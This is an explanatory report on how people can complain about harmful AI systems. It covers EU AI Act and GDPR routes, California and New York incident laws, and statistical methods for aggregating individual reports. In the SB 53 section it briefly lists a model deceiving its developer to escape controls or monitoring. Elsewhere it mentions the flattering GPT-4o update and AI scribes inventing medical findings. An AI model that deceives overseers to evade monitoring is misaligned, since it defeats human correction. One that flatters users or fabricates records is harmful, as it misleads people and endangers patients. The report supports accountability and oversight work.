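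Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person complain to the relevant authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*). Steptoe's law firm note *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that organisations have the same right. Complainants do not have to show that the system harmed them, so a trade union or a researcher could complain on behalf of people who don't know that a system has affected them.

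Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. It does not entitle the complainant to an investigation, a decision, reasons or a reply by a set date. An authority could log a complaint and use it a year later to help choose which companies to inspect, which may be a sensible way to plan inspections but gives the complainant little more than acknowledgement.

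The article does not affect other legal remedies. *Recital 170*, which explains it, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. Some complainants may be able to use national law to challenge an authority that does nothing, but they would have to find out how to do so themselves.

The European Commission's AI Office handles some complaints itself. It supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its web page, *AI Act complaints tool*, requires complainants to identify themselves. They receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. The page gives no deadline for dealing with other complaints and does not commit the Office to deciding them.

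In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office must now say within four months whether it will use its powers, and explain why if it will not. After a complaint from the public, the Office "may" use the same powers, but it does not have to tell the complainant what it decides or why.

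Germany has at least made it easier to find the right authority. Under its implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), anyone can complain to the Federal Network Agency. If another market surveillance authority is responsible, the agency forwards the complaint and tells the complainant where it has gone. In *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, a comment on the draft law for a German consumer federation, Blinn (2026) wanted all later correspondence to go through the same portal as the complaint, as a German law on online services already provides. Blinn warned that complainants could otherwise be passed back and forth between authorities.

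### Explanations, incident reports and recalls

Three other parts of the Act could give a complaint more force. One is the right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when an operator's decision, based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly serious effects. A person who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that staff made with the system's help. Exceptions include systems that run critical infrastructure.

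An explanation can supply the evidence a complaint needs, but it does not oblige the operator to change its decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to explanation to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar one. It is also unclear how firmly authorities will enforce it. Blinn noticed that the notes to Germany's draft law omitted Article 86 from the list of rules that authorities would supervise.

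Articles 72 and 73 set out what developers must do after launch. Under Article 72, the developer of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Complaints could be part of that data, but the article gives complainants no say in what the developer collects or concludes. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for this monitoring, with an optional template.

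Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authority, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a developer's report, but a complaint from the person harmed sets no such deadline. Before reporting, the developer must accept that its system caused or probably caused the harm, and it has an obvious incentive not to.

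Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities the power to force changes to an AI system. An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it must order the company responsible to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its country. A well-documented complaint may give the authority sufficient reason to evaluate a system, but the authority decides whether it does.

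### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an annotated copy of the amended text, gives the dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | In force, with new bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and on child abuse material since 2 December |
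| Duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | In force since August |
| Right to complain (Article 85) and power to order correction or withdrawal (Article 79) | In force since August |
| Explanations, monitoring and incident reports (Articles 86, 72 and 73) | In force since August, but only for high-risk systems |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
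| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The delay also affects Articles 72, 73 and 86. They are not on the list of postponed provisions, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is on that list. Someone refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 already covers credit scoring, because the Act lists credit scoring by name. The lender could reply, with good reason, that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

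Even then, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers and lenders have no such deadline. A company could therefore keep an old scoring tool for years, partly because a major update would bring it under the law.

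Complaints also need an authority to receive them. Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2025, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* says the Commission may start legal proceedings against states that fail to do so. When enforcement began a year later, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) still said that successful enforcement would depend on states appointing and funding these authorities properly.

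### The stronger duty in data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers almost any AI system that uses personal data. Article 77 lets people complain to a data protection authority if they believe someone has handled their own data unlawfully. This right is narrower than the one in Article 85 of the AI Act, which does not require a personal stake, but it comes with much stronger duties to the complainant. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome.

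Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a complainant can go to court if the authority does not deal with a complaint, or does not report on its progress or outcome within three months. They can also challenge a binding decision, including a rejection. The three-month limit is for an update, not a decision, so an authority can meet it by writing that it is still investigating.

The EU's Court of Justice explained how far these duties go in two judgments of 7 December 2023. Both concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, and both began with complaints to the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse.

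In one case, two people had come out of insolvency with their remaining debts cancelled. The public register deletes records of such cancellations after six months, but SCHUFA kept them for three years, which could make it hard to get a loan or rent a flat. The commissioner rejected their complaints and argued that a court could check only whether the commissioner had handled them properly, not whether the decision was right. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a complaint is more than a petition and that national courts must be able to review the substance of the decision in full. It also ruled that SCHUFA could not keep the records for longer than the public register did.

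The other case concerned a woman who could not get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR restricts such decisions and gives people rights to information and human review. The ruling matters beyond credit because many operators buy scores from a developer and describe a member of staff as the decision-maker. Employers in New York can avoid the city's hiring law with a similar argument.

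The court set a limit on this duty in September 2024, in *Land Hessen*. An employee of a savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied or shared the data and would not do so in future. The customer complained to the Hesse commissioner, who found a breach but took no action against the bank. The customer then asked a court to make the commissioner intervene and fine the bank.

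The Court of Justice held that an authority that finds a breach must respond in a way that puts the problem right, but does not always have to issue a formal order or a fine. In exceptional cases it can take no further action, for example if the organisation has already ended the breach and taken steps to prevent another. Complainants therefore have a right to a decision that a court can check, but not to a penalty of their choice. If an employer says it has fixed a biased AI tool, that statement should not count for much until somebody has tested the tool again.

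### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest AI models. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system through which these companies and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents". A report must give the date, describe the incident briefly and explain why it qualifies as critical.

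Very few incidents do. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in ways such as helping to make a biological weapon
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured
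- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. It does not have to reply to members of the public, and the law gives them no way to challenge a failure to respond. Employees have more protection. The largest developers must let staff who work on these risks report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them every month on the investigation.

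It is hard to tell whether anyone outside the companies has used the system. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. That summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so it could leave out some reports from the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws focus on catastrophic harm, and neither lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking it.

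### Where a complaint about a hiring tool could stop

Suppose a German company ranks job applicants with a tool that marks down gaps in employment. This puts women who have taken parental leave at a disadvantage. One of them suspects this after being rejected and complains in December 2026. The last two rows of the table cover the same complaint if it were made in the United States.

| Law | What the authority owes her | Where the complaint could end without a decision |
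|---|---|---|
| AI Act | To take the complaint into account | The hiring rules are not yet in force, or the authority gives other cases priority |
| GDPR | To investigate as appropriate and report progress within three months | The authority keeps sending updates and she cannot afford to sue |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | The office does not review the report, or finds that nobody was killed or injured |
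| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No ruling on her case | Discrimination in hiring is not a critical safety incident |

Under the AI Act, she would have a strong case today only if the tool did something already banned, such as inferring applicants' emotions from their faces. Waiting until 2028 might not help, because the tool would still be exempt if it was on the market before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly.

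If the tool were part of LinkedIn, supervision would be split between two regulators. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists LinkedIn among the platforms whose AI systems the AI Office now supervises, but the employer using the tool would still answer to the German authority. Each regulator could reasonably conclude that the company supervised by the other was mainly at fault.

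The GDPR gives the rejected applicant the best chance of a ruling. If the employer relied heavily on the ranking, the SCHUFA judgment would help her argue that the ranking was itself an automated decision. She would struggle to prove this reliance, because she knows only that she was rejected. The data protection authority can demand the employer's records, so she has good reason to complain to it before going to court. The authority might still decide that the employer handled her data lawfully and that discrimination was a matter for another body.

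She could also sue the employer for discrimination. Applicants in California and New York could do the same under the laws there. A public equality body might help her, since the amended AI Act lets such bodies obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, but there may be few to obtain until the high-risk rules apply. If she won, she would get compensation, but the employer might settle and keep using the tool.

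### Duties that nobody outside can enforce

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a US study from November 2026, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues distinguish an *agency duty*, which officials enforce on one another, from a right that an affected person can invoke. This distinction is useful for comparing these laws. The researchers examined 49 AI policy documents from 19 US states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI. For each of the main documents governing North Carolina's own AI systems, they recorded whether it was binding and who could enforce it.

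North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and notify people the systems may affect. But the notice policy states that it creates no enforceable right, so if an agency fails to tell a benefits claimant about its AI, the claimant cannot enforce the requirement. Gaikwad and colleagues found no measure in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct the state's AI-assisted decisions.

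Claimants can still use the ordinary benefits appeal, which goes through a county hearing and a state hearing to the courts, but they may not know that AI was involved. In July 2026 the state published a plan with 25 recommendations, each with a deadline and a responsible office. They include a public feedback system by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. For the state's own systems, the provisions the researchers examined did not name a law or rule that would turn these promises into rights. One council member told them that the strategic roadmap contains only recommendations, while mandates are in the budget.

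A Colorado law passed in 2026 falls in between. It gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce them. By the same test, Article 85 of the AI Act is close to an agency duty, although anyone may invoke it, and the GDPR gives people a right they can enforce in court.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans might win public trust before anyone can challenge a decision. They present this as a risk that still needs to be tested. They interviewed no residents and had only one report from each of the other 18 states, so their main finding is about North Carolina. The distinction between publishing information and letting people challenge decisions is still useful, because an official list of AI laws can grow quickly without giving a rejected applicant any new way to contest the rejection.

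### Should complainants be able to force a decision?

The SCHUFA insolvency case is a good argument for enforceable rights. Two people went to court after the commissioner rejected their complaints, and the eventual ruling covered everyone in their position. SCHUFA had already cut its storage period for all such entries to six months in 2023, while the case was pending. Without a right to sue the commissioner, their complaints would probably have ended with the rejection.

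Rights in legislation are also harder to remove, because repealing them requires a vote in the legislature. A new administration can rewrite a memorandum in months. Gaikwad and colleagues note that a 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI, and that its 2025 replacement dropped this requirement but kept the inventories.

The main argument against requiring authorities to investigate every complaint is that they have limited staff. Blinn objected that Germany's draft law planned 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency for AI supervision, down from 129. If those 43 people had to investigate every complaint, they would have less time to look for faults that nobody had reported, and New York's experience suggests that people harmed by hiring software rarely complain. Persistent complainants could also take up much of their time. In 2025 the Court of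 Justice ruled that Austria's data protection authority could not refuse a man's complaint simply because he had sent it 77 in about 20 months, and that it would have to show he was abusing the process.

An enforceable right may also favour people with money and confidence. A court case can take years, and a claimant who has lost her benefits may need the money this month. Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge that agency duties can work without private lawsuits if inspectors are competent and independent. An inspector can also choose to investigate the most harmful system instead of responding to the most persistent complainant.

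These objections are much weaker against a duty to answer complaints than against a duty to investigate every one. An authority could group similar complaints, decide within a fixed time whether to investigate, and publish its reasons once for everyone who had complained. A court could then check whether those reasons were sound, and the authority could still put the worst cases first. The EU already places a similar duty on the AI Office, which must give national authorities a reasoned answer within four months. Extending that duty to groups of complainants would cost more, but it would stop an authority from ending a complaint by never deciding what to do with it.

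## Turning individual reports into evidence about the whole system

An authority that groups similar complaints still has to decide whether they come from a fault in the system or from unrelated mistakes. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, by Dai and colleagues, proposes a permanent scheme for deciding this. Affected people would report specific bad experiences with one named system. Whoever ran the scheme would decide in advance which findings should lead to action, then combine the reports as they arrived.

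Findings are more usable when all the reports concern one system. A thousand reports about one hiring tool may reveal a problem its developer can fix, but reports about AI in general show only that AI sometimes goes wrong. The possible responses depend on who runs the reporting scheme. A chatbot company could restore an earlier model, a hospital could change its guidance to doctors, and a charity could go to the press or start a discrimination case.

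Complaints need to be combined as well as answered individually. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks and other lenders, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in its complaint database, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had resulted from these findings.

### What existing reporting schemes lack

| Scheme | What it lacks, compared with the proposal |
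|---|---|
| Vaccine side-effect reports | Nothing, though the usual action is further investigation |
| Aviation safety reports | Power to act on the findings |
| AI incident databases | Reports about one system, detailed analysis of its behaviour, and linked action |
| Flaw disclosure | Combining reports, and action linked to the overall pattern |

Two federal health agencies run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Each report names a vaccine, and officials look for side effects that people report unusually often. When they find one, they investigate and notify the public. They do not automatically withdraw the vaccine, which is sensible because a person can fall ill after a vaccination for some other reason.

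Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the scheme but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a scheme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA also agrees not to fine people or suspend their licences for most accidental violations that they report within ten days.

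NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and NASA sends an alert if they find a hazard. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X". But NASA cannot order such changes, so it relies on the airport or the FAA to make them.

Even a regulator with both the data and the authority to act may fail to act in time. Before an Army helicopter and a passenger plane collided near Washington in 2025, the FAA had already collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026). Those reports may not have come through NASA. NTSB's *Systemic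 Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA neither analysed its safety data sufficiently nor acted in time.

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a rising count could mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention. They searched one database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose far more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, presumably because three of the later entries each described many people.

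Self-driving cars are an exception because companies must report incidents involving them and the distance driven measures how much they are used, as Raaj and McGregor (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. But distance is the wrong measure for some faults, such as Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses.

Flaw disclosure comes from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a weakness so the company can fix it. Dai and colleagues regard a 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and others for reporting AI flaws as an important starting point, but note that such schemes usually resolve reports one at a time, without looking for patterns across them.

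*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The team built a tool that creates one report and can send it to several developers, agencies and databases. The tool does not store reports centrally, which helps protect the people who submit them, but one of the recipients would have to spot any pattern across reports.

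### Audits led by users

Users can also investigate a system together without the operator's help, often on social media, where one person posts an odd result and others check whether they get it too. Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread this way. However, in one study of user-led auditing, participants were unsure whether certain behaviour was harmful when they did not know how it had affected other people.

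More organised audits can overcome that uncertainty. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had volunteers use a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led it to change its algorithm.

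FairFare is a tool that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Dai and colleagues report that its figures helped drivers to organise and led directly to legislation. Many drivers already suspected that the companies were underpaying them, but combined figures are harder to dismiss as a few people's bad luck.

### A test that uses every new report

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than its share of the population would explain. The test runs again after each report, so it can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

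| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The group under test, such as women under 30 |
| μ₀ | The group's share of everyone the system affects |
| μ | The group's underlying share of the reports |
| β | How many times over-represented the group must be to count |
| N | The number of groups under test |
| α | The highest acceptable chance of ever wrongly flagging any group |
| x | 1 if the latest report comes from the group, and 0 if not |
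| λ | The weight the test gives to the latest report, from 0 to 1 |
| ω | The group's evidence score, which starts at zero |

The test begins by assuming that the group is not over-represented, meaning that μ is at most βμ₀. After each report, it adds ln(1 + λ(x − βμ₀)) to the score ω. Reports from the group raise the score, and reports from other people lower it. The test adjusts λ based on the reports so far. It flags the group if the score reaches ln(N/α).

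The researchers call this a betting-style test because it works like a bet that the group is over-represented. If the group is not over-represented, a gambler cannot expect to make money and has at most an α/N chance of ever turning £1 into £(N/α). With N groups, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most α, however often somebody checks the scores. Without this correction, testing 20 unrelated groups at a 5% error rate would give about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

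A group may be over-represented in the reports because it suffers more harm or because its members are more likely to report it. Suppose its members are at most *b* times as likely as average to report a harm. If the group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, its true rate of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm, its true rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average.

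#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users but accounts for 30% of the reports, and someone tests 20 groups with a 5% error rate. The threshold is ln(20/0.05) = ln 400 = 5.99.

A *likelihood-ratio test* is related to the betting-style test but simpler. It compares the probability of each report if the group's true share of reports were 30% with its probability if the group suffered no extra harm. The table shows the calculation for a group that reports as readily as the average user and for one that may report twice as readily.

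| | Reports as readily as average | May report twice as readily |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of reports without extra harm | 10% | 20% |
| Change in score for a report from the group | ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.09861 | ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.40547 |
| Change for a report from anyone else | ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25131 | ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13353 |
| Average change per report | 0.3 × 1.09861 − 0.7 × 0.25131 = 0.15367 | 0.3 × 0.40547 − 0.7 × 0.13353 = 0.02817 |
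| Average number of reports needed | 5.99 ÷ 0.15367 ≈ 39 | 5.99 ÷ 0.02817 ≈ 213 |

The reports are the same in both columns, but the test needs more than five times as many when it allows for readier reporting, 213 instead of 39. The hypothetical benefits agency described earlier, which received 100 complaints a year, would collect 39 in about five months and 213 in just over two years. At the lower estimate of six complaints a year, even 39 would take six and a half years.

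These averages are approximate, and the likelihood-ratio test has an advantage because it is given the 30% figure in advance. The betting-style test has to learn from the reports, and it limits λ to 1. It would need at least 50 reports on average in the easier case.

### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

The researchers tried their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with α set at 10%. The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, with β at 2, and on 5 April, after 80 reports, with β at 3. Published studies later confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

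However, the researchers already knew which illness to look for. Someone running the test in early 2021 would have needed a reason to single out myocarditis, although doctors' published case studies could have provided one. The result also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting-style test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

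The second dataset covered 2019 mortgage applications to three of the largest US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in that year's lending data, even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age to find those in which lenders refused applicants with healthy debt-to-income ratios unusually often. The data contained no complaints, so the researchers simulated them in several ways. The table gives the betting-style test's results for two of these simulations.

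| | Financially healthy applicants most likely to report | Financially healthy applicants least likely to report |
|---|---|---|
| Average reports before the first flag, β = 1.2 | 638 | 403 |
| True risk in the flagged group, compared with average | 1.70 times | 1.65 times |
| Average reports before the first flag, β = 1.8 | 16,425 | 4,629 |
| True risk in the flagged group, compared with average | 1.98 times | 1.76 times |

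The test found groups that really were worse off, even when many of the reports came from people lenders may have had good reason to refuse. A quicker approximate test was less reliable. In one such simulation, with β at 1.6, it first flagged a group after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

Applicants in the simulations were also far more willing to complain than most people are. In the version where financially healthy applicants were most likely to report, 90% of those refused did so. If only 0.3% of the roughly 183,000 applicants in the dataset had complained, the rate at which patients appealed against insurance denials, there would have been about 550 reports. The test needed 638 at its most sensitive setting.

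### Doctors' comments on AI scribes

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined feedback from doctors in a large US hospital system on software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors could comment on each note within the app. The researchers used software to group similar comments, removed the groups unrelated to safety, and then grouped the rest again.

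| | Number |
|---|---|
| Appointments, June 2024 to October 2025 | 50,123 |
| Doctors using the scribe | 470 |
| Doctors who left a written comment | 55 |
| Written comments | 467 |
| Comments left after removing those unrelated to safety | 390 |
| Comments in the largest group, on medication errors | 72 |

The medication errors included wrong doses, misspelled drug names and unclear instructions for gradually reducing a drug's dose. Other comments described invented medical conditions, missing details of discussions about surgery, and statements the scribe attributed to the wrong person.

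The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine. Most of these seem to have come from one sleep specialist who commented often, so their number does not show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The most active doctor wrote 151 comments, about a third of the total.

The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some said the software reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening. Others said it invented diagnoses and examination findings, or that correcting the notes took a lot of work.

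The study established that the scribe made errors that could harm patients, but not how often. Doctors had commented on fewer than 1% of appointments, and many probably corrected mistakes without reporting them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes directly and confirmed 618 errors, using two AI models to challenge each suspected mistake. At that rate, 50,123 notes would contain about 55,000 errors. The comparison is loose because the products and methods differed and some consultations were scripted, but it suggests doctors reported only a tiny share of the errors.

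The hospital study grouped past comments but did not report what the hospital or the software company did about them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments from late 2025 on another scribe, Hyperscribe, each linked to a record of the developer's investigation and its outcome. In one case, the developer changed the scribe's instructions to make it distinguish past medication orders from current ones. A hospital that kept such records could see which complaints had led to a system change and which had ended with advice to the doctor.

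### Weaknesses of relying on reports

The statistical test can miss harm to groups that report less often. If a group suffers three times the average harm but is only a third as likely to report it, its share of the reports will match its share of users, and the test is unlikely to flag it. Better publicity and simpler forms would help, provided that reports reach the right office. Most of the auditors' test calls to New York's 311 line did not.

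An operator should also look for harm that nobody has reported, for example by checking a random sample of cases. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They recommend requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users and others report voluntarily. Compulsory reports would not depend on a victim's confidence or free time, but they would miss harms that the developer had not noticed.

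False reports could trigger an alarm quickly. In the worked example, six in a row at the start would be enough, because each adds about 1.1 to the score and the threshold is 5.99. The 5% error rate covers only false alarms that arise by chance. To guard against fake reports, the body running the scheme could ask for a reference number from a decision letter and check some reports before it acted. It should not dismiss reports just because they arrive together, since a charity might have helped 50 people with genuine complaints to file them in the same week.

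Asking for proof makes it harder to protect people's privacy. Only three of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report anonymously. NASA has a reasonable compromise. Its analysts can phone someone to clarify a report, then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. The statistical test needs only the groups a person belongs to, so an analyst could run it without seeing medical records or conversations. However, engineers may need to see them to find the fault, and someone in a very small group could still be identifiable.

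The test also requires a reliable figure for each group's share of the population. If the group in the worked example made up 20% of users instead of 10%, it would be over-represented by a factor of 1.5 instead of three. Vaccination surveys and mortgage records provide such figures, but outsiders rarely know who uses a chatbot. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's launch. Without usage data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how common such use was.

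Surveys can sometimes supply the missing figures. Mengesha and colleagues combine partial sources into estimates, but don't give an estimate if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Testing whether a group is over-represented would require much greater precision, because even a twofold error could create a false disparity or hide a real one.

Often only the operator has the necessary data, and it may not want anyone to find a problem. An operator that runs its own scheme can fix faults quickly, but it can also define the scheme narrowly or keep the results to itself. Independent schemes have trouble staying funded, and UberCheats, a browser extension that had won praise, no longer exists. One solution would be to require the operator to give an independent body the total number of users in each group. That body could then run the test without seeing individual records.

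### Why a threshold needs someone to enforce it

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for an operator to explain away an inconvenient result and prevents critics from treating every small cluster of complaints as proof of a fault. But an operator that chose its own threshold can usually change it. In the worked example, the operator could respond to an alarm after 39 reports by saying that the group probably reports problems twice as readily as others and deciding to wait for 213 reports. It could also redefine the groups, or accept the result and do nothing.

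A threshold binds the operator only if someone else can see the score and impose a consequence. A hospital's contract with an AI scribe company could give the company 30 days to correct the fault if reports of medication errors pass an agreed level, and allow the hospital to stop paying if it doesn't. A charity testing a bank's lending software would have no such contract, so it could only publish the result or use it as evidence in court.

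A regulator could enforce a threshold for everyone, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that regulators need continuing funds and staff to assess and investigate reports. Regulators may also need to face an enforceable deadline themselves, since the FAA had both the authority and the data to act before the collision near Washington.

The first alarm should probably trigger an investigation with a deadline rather than an automatic shutdown. Otherwise, in the worked example, six people filing fake reports could shut down a system that thousands of others rely on.
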